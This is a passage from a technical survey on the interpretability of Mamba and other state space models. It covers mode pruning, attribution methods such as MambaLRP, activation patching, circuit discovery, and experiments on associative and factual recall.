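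Neither score depends on the data or the final readout, so a mode can score high without affecting any answer, or score low even though its weak signal decides the difficult cases. The scores also treat modes as separate, but neighbouring modes can produce similar responses. In Shikder and colleagues' model, the kernels of two adjacent modes overlap by about 30 per cent, so one could partly compensate for the loss of the other. Ranking modes by how much removing each one changes the output margin on real recordings would address these problems.

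The number of modes a classifier needs also depends on how it was trained. In *Hankel Singular Value Regularization for Highly Compressible State Space Models*, Schwerdtner, Berman and Peherstorfer (2025) trained review classifiers with six layers and 192 states per layer. They reduced each layer with balanced truncation, a method from control engineering. It ranks directions in the state by their Hankel singular values, which combine how strongly the inputs can drive a direction with how strongly that direction affects the output. The method then discards the directions with the smallest values.

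After ordinary training, removing 60 per cent of the states reduced accuracy on film reviews to 71.45 per cent. Schwerdtner and colleagues then added a penalty on the sum of the Hankel singular values during training, which encouraged the computation to concentrate in a few directions. Models trained this way still scored 86.40 per cent on the reviews with 90 per cent of their states removed, which left about 19 per layer. On small greyscale photographs, they scored 81.37 per cent with 80 per cent of the states removed, compared with 21.14 per cent for the ordinary models.

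Two models can classify reviews about equally well even though one spreads the computation over many more modes than the other, so counting the important modes in one trained model doesn't establish how many the task requires. Balanced truncation creates new modes by mixing the original ones, so it can show that a small system is sufficient without identifying which of the original modes were important.

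Models can also need more modes to learn a solution than to carry it out. In *The Curious Case of In-Training Compression of State Space Models*, Chahine, Rus and colleagues (2025) removed states from linear recurrent units, another type of diagonal SSM, during training. The table compares these compressed models with full-sized models and with models trained at the smaller size from the start.

| Task | Full size | Reduced during training | Small from the start |
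|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 97.3 (256 states) | 95.9 (13 states) | 92.6 (13 states) |
| Small photographs | 86.5 (384 states) | 84.4 (57 states) | 78.2 (57 states) |
| Film reviews | 84.7 (192 states) | 82.2 (95 states) | 82.7 (95 states) |

The state counts are averages per layer. On digits and photographs, models that started large clearly outperformed models of the same final size that started small. Thirteen states were enough to represent a fairly accurate digit classifier, but training was less likely to produce it without the extra states. On film reviews, starting large gave no advantage.

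These results suggest that a much shorter version of Shikder and colleagues' formula could work for some classifiers. Nobody has yet pruned a model and then measured the remaining interactions. A model trained to be compressible would be a good place to start, because it could have few enough modes for researchers to examine every pair.

Selective models are harder to reduce this way. When Padhy and colleagues removed 45 per cent of the states from a Mamba trained on film reviews, its accuracy fell from 82.98 to 81.19 per cent. Their score assumes that each mode has a constant λ_n, which is not true of Mamba. They suggest estimating the energy over many settings of the gates, while Chahine and colleagues propose averaging the update over the inputs before reducing the state. Either average would describe how a mode usually behaves, which may differ from how it behaves on a particular text.

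## How can a prediction of a selective model be traced back to its inputs?

Mamba has no fixed kernel, but once it has read a particular text, all its updates are known numbers. Holding those numbers fixed makes the recurrence linear, so an analyst can split the output into a contribution from each token. Methods that score inputs by their contribution to one prediction are called attribution methods.

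### A hidden attention matrix

Write the selective update as

x_i = A_i x_(i−1) + B_i u_i

y_i = C_i x_i

where the layer computes A_i, B_i and C_i from its input at position i. Starting from a state of zero and substituting each step into the next gives

y_i = Σ_(j≤i) α_ij u_j, with α_ij = C_i (A_i A_(i−1) … A_(j+1)) B_j

When j = i, there are no A factors, and the weight is C_i B_i. *The Hidden Attention of Mamba Models* (Ali, Zimerman and Wolf, 2024) calls the table of these weights a hidden attention matrix, by analogy with the attention weights in a transformer.

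Suppose a sequence has three tokens and the model has one mode, with every B and C equal to 1, A_2 = 0.9 and A_3 = 0.1. The output at token 3 then gives token 1 a weight of 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, token 2 a weight of 0.1, and token 3 a weight of 1. If A_3 were 0.9, the first two weights would be 0.81 and 0.9. A single small value of A therefore removes most of the contribution of earlier tokens, both at that position and at all later ones, because the weights of those tokens at later positions also contain A_3.

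Unlike a transformer's attention weights, these weights can be negative and need not add up to 1. There are also far more matrices, since every channel (feature) has its own. The smallest Vision Mamba, a version of Mamba for images, has 384 channels per layer, while a comparable transformer has three attention heads. To get a single map, Ali and colleagues average the matrices over channels, add the identity matrix to represent the path that bypasses the layer, and multiply the results across layers. Averaging can cancel positive and negative weights, and it counts a channel with no effect on the answer as much as any other.

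The matrix covers only the recurrence. The short convolution mixes neighbouring tokens before the recurrence, so the weight for position j applies to a blend of tokens. After the recurrence, the multiplicative gate can shrink the output to almost zero, and the normalization and later layers transform the result. Ali and colleagues partly address this with a second method, which multiplies the averaged matrix by the gradient of the class score with respect to the gated output.

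Ali and colleagues tested their maps on ImageNet photographs by blacking out pixels and averaging the classifier's accuracy over the removal of 10 to 90 per cent of the image. When they removed the highest-ranked pixels first, accuracy averaged 16.6 per cent for Vision Mamba with the gradient-based method and 15.4 per cent for a transformer with the equivalent method. Lower is better in this test, because it means the map found pixels that the model needed. When they removed the lowest-ranked pixels first, a test in which higher is better, accuracy averaged 39.6 per cent for Vision Mamba and 48.1 per cent for the transformer. They warn against using such figures to rank the two models, and suspect that Vision Mamba is more sensitive to black patches.

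The weights also don't measure a token's influence on the update itself. Suppose the inputs in the three-token example are 1, 1 and 0. The output at token 3 is then 0.19, and token 3 contributes nothing to the sum because its input is zero. But if we replace it with a neutral token for which A_3 is 1, the output rises to 1.9. So token 3 cut the earlier tokens' contribution by 90%, even though its own contribution is counted as zero. This can happen in a real Mamba layer, where A_3 depends on all the channels and the input to any one of them may be zero.

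### Passing relevance back through the network

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) explains a prediction by distributing the predicted class's score backwards through the whole network, one layer at a time, until it reaches the inputs. Its guiding principle is conservation, meaning the relevance in each layer adds up to the same total.

*MambaLRP* (Rezaei Jafari, Montavon and colleagues, 2024) adapted this method to Mamba. It starts from a simple rule that multiplies each input by the derivative of the score with respect to that input. For a linear score such as 3a + 2b, the rule gives 3a and 2b, which add up to the score. The paper identifies three places in a Mamba layer where the sum no longer equals the score.

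Calculating relevance as the input times the derivative fails for SiLU, a nonlinear function similar to GELU that multiplies its input z by σ(z), a number between 0 and 1. At z = 2 the output is 1.76, but this rule gives a relevance of 2.18. At z = −2 the output is −0.24, but the rule gives +0.18, which has the wrong sign. MambaLRP treats σ(z) as a constant when it takes the derivative, which makes the relevance equal to the output.

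The selective update fails because A_i, B_i and C_i depend on the input, which adds extra terms to the derivative. MambaLRP holds all three constant at the values they took for this input. Relevance then passes through the recurrence in proportion to the terms α_ij u_j. This step therefore uses the same weights as the hidden attention matrix and, like that matrix, does not capture a token's effect when it erases the state.

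The gate multiplies two branches that both depend on the input. If each branch is linear, their product is quadratic, and multiplying the input by the gradient doubles the relevance, just as z times the derivative of z² is 2z². MambaLRP treats half of the product as a constant when computing the gradient, so each branch receives half of the relevance and the total is correct.

With these repairs, the relevance of the inputs nearly adds up to the class score. The remaining gap comes from constants in the linear and convolution layers, which don't come from any input. But conservation is a weak requirement, because a method that assigned the whole score to the first word of every review would satisfy it perfectly.

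### Testing the scores by removing inputs

A better test is to remove inputs in order of relevance. If the relevance scores are right, removing the most relevant inputs first should make the class score drop sharply, while removing the least relevant first should leave it almost unchanged. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues plotted the class score for both orders and measured the area between the two curves. The table gives their results for a Mamba with 2.8 billion parameters on film reviews and on short biographies labelled by medical occupation, and for Vision Mamba on ImageNet. A larger area is better, and a random order gives about zero.

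| Method | Film reviews | Biographies | Images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple gradient rule | −0.04 | −1.43 | −0.02 |
| Hidden attention, averaged | 0.45 | 2.24 | 2.43 |
| Hidden attention with gradients | 0.34 | 5.33 | 2.68 |
| LRP without the Mamba rules | 0.82 | 5.31 | 2.55 |
| MambaLRP | 1.16 | 7.08 | 4.72 |

The simple gradient rule did no better than a random order on reviews and images, and much worse on biographies. MambaLRP scored highest on all three, as well as on the other text datasets and model sizes in the study.

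Omitting one repair at a time showed that the rule for the selective update mattered most. Without it, the score fell from 1.98 to 0.58 on film reviews with the smallest Mamba, and from 4.72 to 0.14 on images. Without the gate rule, the scores were 1.72 and 4.02. Without the SiLU rule, they were 1.94 and 4.62, only slightly lower than with all the rules, even though SiLU can reverse the sign of the relevance. So how badly a step violates conservation in principle does not reliably predict how much it distorts the ranking of inputs.

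The maps can expose shortcuts. In one ImageNet photograph, MambaLRP assigned relevance to a watermark in Chinese as well as to the object. In the medical biographies, gendered words made up 5.8 per cent of the five most relevant tokens for "nurse" in the smallest Mamba, and all of them were female. An earlier study found a figure of 24 per cent for GPT-2, a transformer.

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues also looked for long-range context in 127 documents of up to 8,192 tokens. When the smallest Mamba model continued each text, most of the relevant tokens were among the last few, but some were spread throughout the document. For example, when the model gave 1972 as the year of an album's release, earlier dates in the text received relevance. The researchers take this as evidence that Mamba can retrieve distant information. Deleting those dates and checking whether 1972 became less likely would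 test this more directly.

### Scoring the effect of the gates

Attribution methods published in 2026 deal with some of what MambaLRP holds constant. Kakati and Puhan (2026), in *MambaLIFT*, a preprint that has not yet gone through peer review, explain the difference between a class score and the score for a reference input, for which they use random noise. When a product ab changes from its reference value a⁰b⁰, their method assigns

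R_a = b⁰ Δa + ½ Δa Δb

to a, and the mirror image of this to b. Changes in A_i therefore receive relevance of their own. In the three-token example, take the neutral token as the reference for token 3 and leave the others unchanged. The output falls by 1.71, from 1.9 to 0.19, and the rule assigns the whole fall to A_3 and through it to token 3.

They tested the method on VMamba, an image classifier that scans each picture in four directions. In both sizes of the model, MambaLIFT ranked pixels more faithfully than MambaLRP when they replaced pixels with the average colour, but not when they used a blurred version of the image. Which method looks better can therefore depend on the replacement, which supports Ali and colleagues' worry about black patches.

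*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) addresses this problem with a stricter definition, under which an attribution is faithful only if its scores predict the effects of interventions that the model learned to handle in training. Masking a word is such an intervention for a model trained on masked text. A classifier trained only on complete photographs has not learned to handle grey patches, so its score might fall simply because the patched image is unlike its training data.

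MambaLIFT's scores add up to the difference in class score, to within rounding error. But Kakati and Puhan found that the effects of intervening on separate parts of the model did not add up in the same way. They conclude that their breakdown accounts for the score but does not predict what an intervention would do.

Instead of using a backward pass, *READ* (Trędowicz, Kubaty and colleagues, 2026) unrolls the recurrence only at the position that the classifier reads. In VideoMamba, a Mamba model for video, that position holds a special class token, which comes last in the backward scan. Unrolling gives each video token's exact contribution to the state at that position, but converting it into a contribution to the class score requires approximations.

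One difficulty is the final normalization, which rescales the activations to a standard size. A token that only makes them larger therefore doesn't change the class score, but projecting each contribution onto the readout weights for a class would still give it credit. Trędowicz and colleagues remove the part of the readout direction that gives this credit, which made up 32 to 44 per cent of the direction in their measurements. They also average the gradient over the whole change a layer makes, instead of taking it at one point, because a typical layer changes the activations by about a quarter of their size.

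Trędowicz and colleagues then spread each score over the neighbouring tokens that the short convolution had mixed. They call the final score a first-order estimate because the method treats later layers as if they passed each contribution on unchanged. They also suppress locations where different layers disagree, which makes the maps cleaner but takes them further from the exact sum.

### Does agreement with human gaze validate a map?

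Stefani, Parpaiola and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Human and Model Attention*, compared attribution maps with recordings of where people looked. They trained three kinds of image classifier without gaze data: a convolutional network (ResNet-50), a vision transformer, and Vision Mamba. The gaze recordings came from 25 non-experts identifying bird species, one radiologist reading chest X-rays, and 20 people looking at faces.

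The table gives results on test images of birds and X-rays. Similarity equals 1 if the maps are identical and is based on the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures the distance between two distributions. Correlation measures whether the model's map is stronger where people looked more. In the frozen transformer, training changed only the class token and the final layer.

| Model and explanation method | Birds: accuracy (%) | Similarity | Correlation | X-rays: accuracy (%) | Similarity | Correlation |
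|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, Grad-CAM | 84.5 | 0.61 | 0.74 | 78.5 | 0.55 | 0.15 |
| ResNet-50, Score-CAM | 84.5 | 0.57 | 0.69 | 78.5 | 0.74 | 0.35 |
| Transformer, LRP | 87.6 | 0.54 | 0.60 | 81.3 | 0.48 | 0.16 |
| Frozen transformer, LRP | 83.7 | 0.52 | 0.57 | 73.8 | 0.65 | −0.04 |
| Vision Mamba, MambaLRP | 84.3 | 0.34 | 0.13 | 63.6 | 0.82 | −0.01 |

On X-rays, Vision Mamba had the lowest accuracy and the highest similarity to the radiologist's gaze, but almost no correlation with it. Stefani and colleagues interpret this to mean that the model's map highlights the right regions but with the wrong intensity.

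A simpler explanation is that Vision Mamba's map is spread over nearly the whole X-ray. The published similarities do not fit the formula in the paper, but they fit 1 minus the square root of the divergence, calculated with natural logarithms. Compared with a gaze map that is three times as dense in one half of the image as in the other, a uniform map scores 0.82 on that measure and 0.87 on chi-square similarity, the study's other measure of overlap. Vision Mamba had the same two scores. A uniform map with a little random variation would also have a correlation near zero. Stefani and colleagues report no scores for a uniform map, so their results cannot rule out this explanation.

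Even a good match with gaze would reveal little about the model's mechanism. The two ResNet-50 rows are for the same network and the same predictions, so the explanation method alone accounts for the difference in their similarity to gaze on X-rays, 0.55 with one method and 0.74 with the other. On birds, ResNet-50 and Vision Mamba are almost equally accurate, but their agreement with gaze differs greatly. Freezing the transformer brought its X-ray maps closer to the radiologist's gaze on the similarity measure but made its diagnoses worse.

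The Mamba maps also have problems of their own. Gaze cannot be negative, so the researchers discarded all negative relevance, including any evidence against the predicted class. The gate rule in their paper sends all the relevance through the recurrent branch, whereas MambaLRP splits it equally, which Rezaei Jafari and colleagues found more faithful.

Gaze recordings are still useful for finding suspicious cases to test. If a classifier's map highlights a watermark that no radiologist would look at, researchers can remove the watermark and see whether the diagnosis changes. The evidence about the model comes from that test rather than from the gaze recording.

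### The same scores from different computations

Even an accurate attribution does not show what the model computes from the inputs it highlights. Suppose one classifier computes a + b and another computes 2ab. When a and b are both 1, both output 2, and MambaLRP's rules give each input a relevance of 1. But if we set a to 0, the first output falls to 1 and the second to 0.

The same ambiguity arises in reviews. A map that highlights both words in "not bad" could come from a model that adds a fixed score for each word or from one in which "not" reverses the effect of "bad". Maheswaranathan and Sussillo distinguished these possibilities in their GRU by removing the modifier directions from its state. Attribution can identify the words worth studying in this way, but finding out how they combine requires experiments on the state.

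### How a gate could learn to filter tokens

A theory of training approaches the computation from the other side, by asking what gates a Mamba layer would learn on data with known structure. Shandirasegaran, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Mamba's Training Dynamics*, study one simplified layer followed by a small network with ReLU, whose outputs the model averages over positions. Its gate is

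g_i = σ(w · u_i)

where w is a list of weights that training adjusts. As in Gu and Dao's one-mode formula, the layer keeps a share 1 − g_i of the old state and writes the new token with strength g_i. Training starts with w at zero, so every gate starts at 0.5.

The data are synthetic. Each token is one of a set of mutually perpendicular patterns plus a little noise. Two of the patterns, "plus" and "minus", are related to the class, and the rest are filler.

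In the first kind of data, the class is whichever pattern, plus or minus, occurs more often. Shandirasegaran and colleagues prove that w comes to point towards both patterns, so the gate opens wider for them. With enough examples and training steps, the model classifies new sequences without error. The numbers of examples and steps needed both grow with the inverse square of the gap between the two patterns' frequencies, so halving the gap quadruples them.

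The gate only partly ignores filler in this experiment, although the paper describes it as ignoring filler. The alignment of w with filler stayed near its starting value of zero, which leaves the gate near 0.5, so each filler token erases about half of the state. The state therefore cannot carry a count of votes across a long stretch of filler, but the average over positions can still collect the votes.

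The second kind of data produces a better filter. Every sequence contains two plus tokens and two minus tokens, and the class depends on which pair is close together. Counting them can't identify the class, so the gate barely changes for plus and minus. For filler, w becomes strongly negative and the gate closes, so filler neither enters the state nor erases it.

Distance has a large effect on how quickly this happens. With every gate starting at 0.5, the trace of a token halves at each position, and the number of training steps grows in inverse proportion to

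(1/2)^p − (1/2)^n

where p is the distance between the plus tokens in positive examples and n is the distance in negative ones. If n is 10, increasing p from 2 to 6 requires about 17 times as many steps. The number of examples in the guarantee grows with the square of this, or about 290 times.

These results show that, under strong assumptions, ordinary training can turn a selective update into a filter. The model has one layer and no short convolution, and the matrices that produce B and C keep their initial values. The gate depends only on the current token, so "bad" would get the same gate value whether or not "not" came before it. Real words also do not divide neatly into relevant patterns and filler, as the GRU's response to "two" in restaurant reviews illustrates.

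Shandirasegaran and colleagues tested their predictions only on synthetic sequences. To check them on real reviews, one could record a trained Mamba's gate values for sentiment words and neutral words, then fix the gates at their average values and count how many classifications change.

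## Which components of Mamba move information between positions?

The attribution methods above decompose the recurrence, but a Mamba layer also combines information from nearby tokens in its short convolution. To process "not bad", for example, the convolution could combine the two words, or the state could carry "not" forward until the model reads "bad". Both can produce the same answer, and researchers tell them apart by changing activations inside the layer.

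### Routes through a layer

Each position in the text has its own list of numbers, called the residual stream, which every layer reads and adds to. A layer of the original Mamba does this in five steps:

1. It converts the position's numbers into two branches.
2. In the main branch, the short convolution takes a weighted sum of the current position and the three before it, separately for each channel, and SiLU transforms the result.
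3. The layer computes Δ, B and C from this result, updates the state and reads an output from it.
4. The second branch acts as a gate and multiplies the output.
5. The layer adds the gated output to the residual stream at the same position.

Only the convolution and the state bring in information from other positions. The gate can suppress information that has already arrived, and the residual stream passes it up to later layers at the same position. One convolution reaches back three tokens, so convolutions stacked over two layers reach back six, and over nine layers, 27. The state can reach back to the start of the text in a single layer, unless later updates have erased the information.

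In a recurrent model, patching an activation at one position can change the states at all later positions, so which activation researchers patch determines which route for information between positions the experiment tests.

| Intervention | What it changes directly |
|---|---|
| Replace the layer's input at position t | The convolution's output at t and the next three positions, and every state from t onwards |
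| Replace one term of the convolution's sum | The path from one token to one nearby position |
| Replace the state after position t | Everything the recurrence carries past t, whichever token it came from |
| Set the weight α_ij to zero | The contribution of position j to the output at position i |
| Replace the layer's output at position t | What later layers receive at t |

In the earlier three-token example, if every input is 1, the output at token 3 is 1.19. Replacing the state after token 2 with zero lowers the output to 1, because it removes the contributions of both earlier tokens. Setting α_31 to zero removes only token 1's contribution and lowers the output to 1.10.

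A patch can also restore the right answer without revealing how the information travelled. *Refit the Probe* (2026) tested a Mamba with 130 million parameters on two synthetic tasks, judging whether a count is odd or even and matching brackets. The researchers took a late layer's output at the position where the model answers in a clean run and copied it into a corrupted run. This restored 97.5 and 98.4 per cent of the gap in the correct label's score on the two tasks, although the last layer still received corrupted activations at every other position. The answer had therefore reached the answering position by that late layer, but either route in the earlier layers could have brought it there.

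### A bottleneck in layer 39

Ensign and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba*, used several of these interventions on a 370-million-parameter model trained on ordinary text. It has 48 layers, numbered from 0. In a typical prompt, three friends, Isaac, Lucas and Lauren, go to an office, and the prompt ends with "Lauren and Isaac gave a necklace to". The correct next word is "Lucas", the name that appears only once. The model answered about 96 per cent of such prompts correctly.

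For each prompt, the researchers made a corrupted version with a different answer. They either replaced one name throughout or changed which names appeared twice. They then compared the scores of the two competing answers, using the measure

(patched difference − corrupted difference) / (clean difference − corrupted difference)

This equals 1 if the patched model prefers the correct name as strongly as it does on the clean prompt, and 0 if it behaves as it does on the corrupted one.

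Patching each layer's input at each position had the largest effects in layers 0 and 39. Setting either layer's output to zero also severely impaired performance. By contrast, removing about half of the model's layers, one after another, caused little loss of accuracy.

Layer 0 might matter because it moves information between positions or because it transforms each name in place. To find out, Ensign and Garriga-Alonso fed corrupted activations into the convolution of every layer, which also corrupts the recurrence after it. They then restored whichever layer helped most, and repeated this until accuracy reached about 90 per cent. Layer 39 was always restored first, and layers 39 and 15 were in every final set of restored layers. Layer 0 was absent from 82 per cent of the sets, so it usually transforms names in place.

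This method removes only the movement of information that differs between the clean and corrupted prompts. A signal that both prompts share, such as one indicating that the next word should be a name, would remain in every layer.

### How layer 39 handles the names

Layer 39's state seemed to receive each name one token late, so either an earlier layer or layer 39's own convolution had moved the name. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso patched the convolution's terms separately and found that, at the token after each name, the important term was the one that reads one position back. The convolution in layer 39 therefore shifts the name forward before the recurrence stores it. They do not know why it does this. They also found that the term reading three positions back was always zero in this model, probably because of a bug in the training code, so the model's convolutions reach only two tokens back.

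They next tested whether editing a name inside the layer could change the model's answer. For each name, they averaged the input to the recurrence over 50 to 100 prompts. They then subtracted the original name's average from the input and added another name's average. This raised the new name's score above the original's more than 95 per cent of the time. Averages from the first three name positions were interchangeable, but worked much less well in the fourth and fifth, where a name appears for the second time.

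The researchers infer that the layer stores names linearly in its state, with a fixed direction representing each name. However, they edited the input to the recurrence, and the layer also computes Δ, B and C from that input. The layer multiplies several quantities that all depend on the input and adds the product to the state, so an edit that is linear in the input need not be linear in the state. Adding the same kind of average difference directly to the state would test the claim.

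The difference between first and second mentions also suggests that earlier layers contribute. The third and fifth names both come right after another name and the word "and", so a convolution that reaches two tokens back cannot distinguish their positions. Some layer before 39 must provide the information that the fifth name is a repeat.

Layer 39's output mattered only at the last token, where the model gives its answer. The evidence so far supports a partial account in which the convolution delivers names to the recurrence, the state carries them to the end of the prompt, and layer 39 passes the result to later layers.

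### The automatic circuit

Ensign and Garriga-Alonso also searched for a circuit, a subset of the model's connections that can perform the task alone. They treated each layer as a node that can send its output to any later layer, which gives 1,225 possible connections, including those from the input and to the output. They ranked these connections using edge attribution patching, which estimates from gradients how much each one affects the answer. They then kept the smallest top-ranked set that reached 85 per cent accuracy, replacing the activations on all other connections with corrupted ones. Finally, they tested smaller connections inside the layers one at a time and removed those that made almost no difference.

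The final circuit was correct on 88 per cent of held-out prompts and scored 0.84 on the measure above, so it preserves most of the model's preference for the right name. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso plot its connections but do not say how many there are.

A version of the search that scored each token position separately gives a better idea of the circuit's size. At the five name positions, it kept 184 of the 195 possible connections from the 39 earlier layers to layer 39. The circuit therefore includes far more than a few layers, although many of its connections may contribute little. Removing all of layer 39's outgoing connections except those at the last token lowered accuracy only from 85.2 to 83.8 per cent.

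Scoring positions separately also avoids an error that *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (2025) describes. If a connection helps at one position and hurts at another, adding the two effects can make it look unimportant. The circuit with 88 per cent accuracy came from a search that ignored positions, so it may be missing such connections.

The largest omission is that the experiments do not show how the model favours the name mentioned only once, which it must do to answer "Lucas". The second mention might cancel the first in the state, or layer 39 might store both for later layers to compare. Plots of how Δ adds and removes information gave the researchers little insight. The experiments also do not show what layer 15 contributes or how the layers after 39 turn the result into a word.

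A search that finds one complete circuit may still miss another that matters just as much. In *A Circuit, Not The Circuit*, Jiang and Zhang (2026) studied heads in Mamba-2, which are groups of channels that share a decay factor. Some heads respond especially strongly to boundary tokens, such as line breaks, and disabling a selected set of these heads changed the model's behaviour. Disabling an almost entirely different set had at least as large an effect.

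### How Mamba links a key to its value

The names in these prompts don't have to be paired with anything, but many questions about a text depend on which items belong together. Associative recall is a synthetic task that isolates the ability to remember such pairings. In the sequence A 2 C 3 F 9 D 1, the letters are keys and the numbers are values. Given this sequence followed by the query C, the model should answer 3.

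Transformers usually solve this by induction. One layer copies information about each key to the position of its value, and a later layer uses the query to find the matching value. In *Mechanistic Evaluation of Transformers and State Space Models*, Arora, Rathi and colleagues (2025) tested whether SSMs do the same. They trained small two-layer models on sequences with 32 pairs, corrupted the relevant key, and restored the second layer's original input at one position at a time. The table gives the percentage probability of the correct answer for models with 256 features. Based is a model that combines short convolutions with a form of attention that needs less compute than standard attention.

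| Model | Original | Key corrupted | Restored at value | Restored at query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 100.0 | 4.8 | 100.0 | 4.3 |
| Based | 98.5 | 7.4 | 98.5 | 7.1 |
| Mamba | 90.3 | 4.9 | 5.4 | 90.3 |

In the transformer and Based, the first layer moves the key to the value's position, and the second layer retrieves the value. In Mamba, the first layer already retrieves the value, so restoring the query position is enough. Tests of one-layer models confirmed this, as Mamba reached 96.25 per cent accuracy whereas transformers failed.

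Mamba could learn the key-value task only with its short convolution. Models without a convolution, or with one that covered only the current token, failed almost completely. Extending the convolution to the previous token was enough for them to learn the task, which makes sense because each value comes directly after its key.

The latest version of the paper revises its account of Mamba to include an induction step, which these results alone suggest is absent. Arora and colleagues found this step by patching the convolution's output inside each layer. In nine of the ten Mamba models that performed reasonably well, the first layer's convolution carried the key past its value to the next key. In the example, this brings information about C and 3 together at F, where the recurrence can store the pair. In the tenth model, the second layer's convolution carried the key to the value. The researchers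 now count Mamba's mechanism as induction because the model first associates the pair and then retrieves it, even though both steps usually happen in one layer.

Models probably do not need to combine the pair in this particular place. Models whose convolution covers only two tokens also learned the task, although such a convolution cannot carry a key as far as the next key. They must combine the pair somewhere else.

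Arora and colleagues then made the association harder by separating keys from their values. Their second synthetic task, associative treecall, uses a random grammar to generate sequences with a tree structure, and the model has to name the parent of a given symbol. The distance between a symbol and its parent varies, so a rule such as "look one token back" does not work. Mamba with its convolutions matched or outperformed every other architecture they tested.

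Mamba could also learn this task without convolutions. The largest such model scored 93.4 per cent, ahead of Based at 92.2. Restoring its activations at the value's position now recovered most of the performance, so the model had learned a two-layer form of induction similar to a transformer's. The recurrence can therefore associate items, at least on this task, but Mamba tends to use the convolution when it has one.

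Part of the performance comes from memorization, because the grammar makes some query-answer pairs more common than others. All the architectures did much worse on pairs that had never occurred in training. The largest transformer's accuracy fell from 95.62 to 68.12 per cent. Mamba also generalized to some of the new pairs.

### Why reversed sequences are difficult

The convolution that helps Mamba associate neighbouring tokens also makes its representations depend on the order of those tokens. Suppose a convolution weights three tokens, from oldest to newest, by 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7. The output is 2.6 for the inputs 1, 2, 3 and 1.4 for the inputs 3, 2, 1. With equal weights, both orders would give the same output.

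*Achilles' Heel of Mamba* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) investigates the consequences with two synthetic tasks. In one, four symbols each represent an operation, and the model must apply the operations in a pair of symbols in turn. The researchers gave the pair 3–4 a special answer that broke this rule, and left 4–3 out of the training data. A model that treats reversed pairs as equivalent should give 4–3 the special answer, while one that combines the operations should follow the rule.

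When Mamba generalized at all, it almost always followed the rule, using the convolution to do so. Blocking the recurrence from carrying the relevant tokens forward left its answers nearly unchanged. Replacing the convolution's outputs with those from a 4–3 sequence made Mamba give the 4–3 answer for almost every other pair. When the researchers trained Mamba with all the convolution's weights fixed at 1, it tended to treat reversed pairs as equivalent. Adding a convolution to a transformer made it more likely to follow the rule.

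In the other task, Mamba saw five orderings of the same three numbers, followed by the reverse of one of them, and had to identify the original. Random tokens before the reversed ordering prevented the convolutions from reaching the five candidates directly. Mamba reached 100 per cent accuracy on the training examples but did no better than guessing on new ones, while a transformer solved the task.

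Chen and colleagues fixed the problem by adding a positional encoding, which marks each token's position, and a connection that carries the tokens past the convolution, so the recurrence also receives them unmixed. The modified Mamba answered new examples accurately and did much better than chance on numbers it had not seen in training.

The researchers conclude that the convolution causes the problem, not the recurrence. The experiments with fixed weights support this, but the successful fix changed two things at once. On the task with operations, a positional encoding alone led one version of Mamba to treat reversed pairs as equivalent, even with its ordinary convolution. An uneven convolution therefore makes symmetric solutions harder to learn, but not impossible.

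### Recalling real facts

Larger models trained on ordinary text can be tested on facts they have already learned, rather than on tasks designed to isolate a mechanism. Sharma, Atkinson and Bau (2024), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba*, compared a 2.8-billion-parameter Mamba with Pythia, a transformer of the same size. In both models, they located factual recall at the end of the subject, such as "Music" in "Beats Music is owned by". They suggest this is because a model reading from left to right can first recognize the whole subject there.

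Sharma and colleagues blocked the information a token sends to all later tokens. In *Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow*, Endy, Grosbard and colleagues (2025) blocked individual connections by setting the weights α_ij to zero. They applied each block to nine consecutive layers and used 672 facts that all their models completed correctly.

Blocking the flow of information from the subject to the last token in layers somewhat past the middle clearly lowered the probability of the correct answer in every model (Mamba, Mamba-2, the larger Falcon-Mamba and the transformer GPT-2). GPT-2 relied on the words that express the relation, such as "is owned by", most in its early layers, whereas the Mamba models relied on them in later ones.

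The knockout blocks only the recurrence and leaves the convolutions working. In principle, nine layers of convolutions could carry the subject to the end of a prompt as short as the Beats Music one. Blocking the recurrence still reduced the probability, so the convolutions did not fully replace it. The experiment cannot show how much the convolutions contribute in the intact model.

To find which parts of the state carried the subject, Endy and colleagues also ranked the features in each layer by how slowly their modes decay according to the trained weights. Blocking only the slowest third had nearly the same effect as blocking all of them, while blocking the fastest third had almost none. This is consistent with slow modes carrying facts across the sentence. The ranking is approximate because the actual decay in a sentence also depends on Δ.

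In Mamba and Falcon-Mamba, blocking the last token's contribution to its own output in the last nine layers raised the probability of the correct answer to nearly 1, however low it had been before. The researchers have no explanation for this. Blocking a contribution by setting weights to zero clearly does more than remove information, so when blocking lowers the probability, part of the fall might come from putting the model in an unnatural condition.

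### When the model also has attention

In the hybrid models tested so far, the attention layers do most of the retrieval. *Some Attention is All You Need for Retrieval* (Michalak and Abreu, 2025) examines Jamba, a hybrid that uses Mamba layers, and two sizes of RecurrentGemma. Disabling attention reduced accuracy at finding a piece of information in the context to zero, while keeping only 15 per cent of the attention heads preserved nearly perfect retrieval. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) reports that the attention layers also had the dominant effect when researchers steered two hybrids by changing their activations.

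These experiments show how the trained hybrids divide retrieval between attention and recurrent layers, but not what recurrent layers could learn to do without attention. Michalak and Abreu disabled attention after training, so the recurrent layers had never needed to retrieve anything alone. Arora and colleagues removed Mamba's convolutions before training, so the model could have learned another solution.

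Comparing the damage from removing different layers also requires a control, because disabling a layer with a large output may disrupt the model whatever that output contains. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) introduces one for a hybrid image classifier. Instead of removing a block, the researchers take the change that removal would cause, shuffle it across the channels, and add it to the activations. The shuffled change has the same size at every token but different content. If it lowers accuracy as much as removing the block does, the block's specific content may not matter. A difference between Mamba and attention blocks could also be due to their depth, since all the Mamba blocks in each hybrid stage of MambaVision come before all the attention blocks.

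### From templates to ordinary text

The recurrence's importance is the best-supported finding outside synthetic tasks, since several pretrained models use it to carry real facts to the last token, but these facts appear in short, simple prompts. Endy and colleagues found similar patterns when they included every fact that each model could complete correctly, but they did not test long documents.

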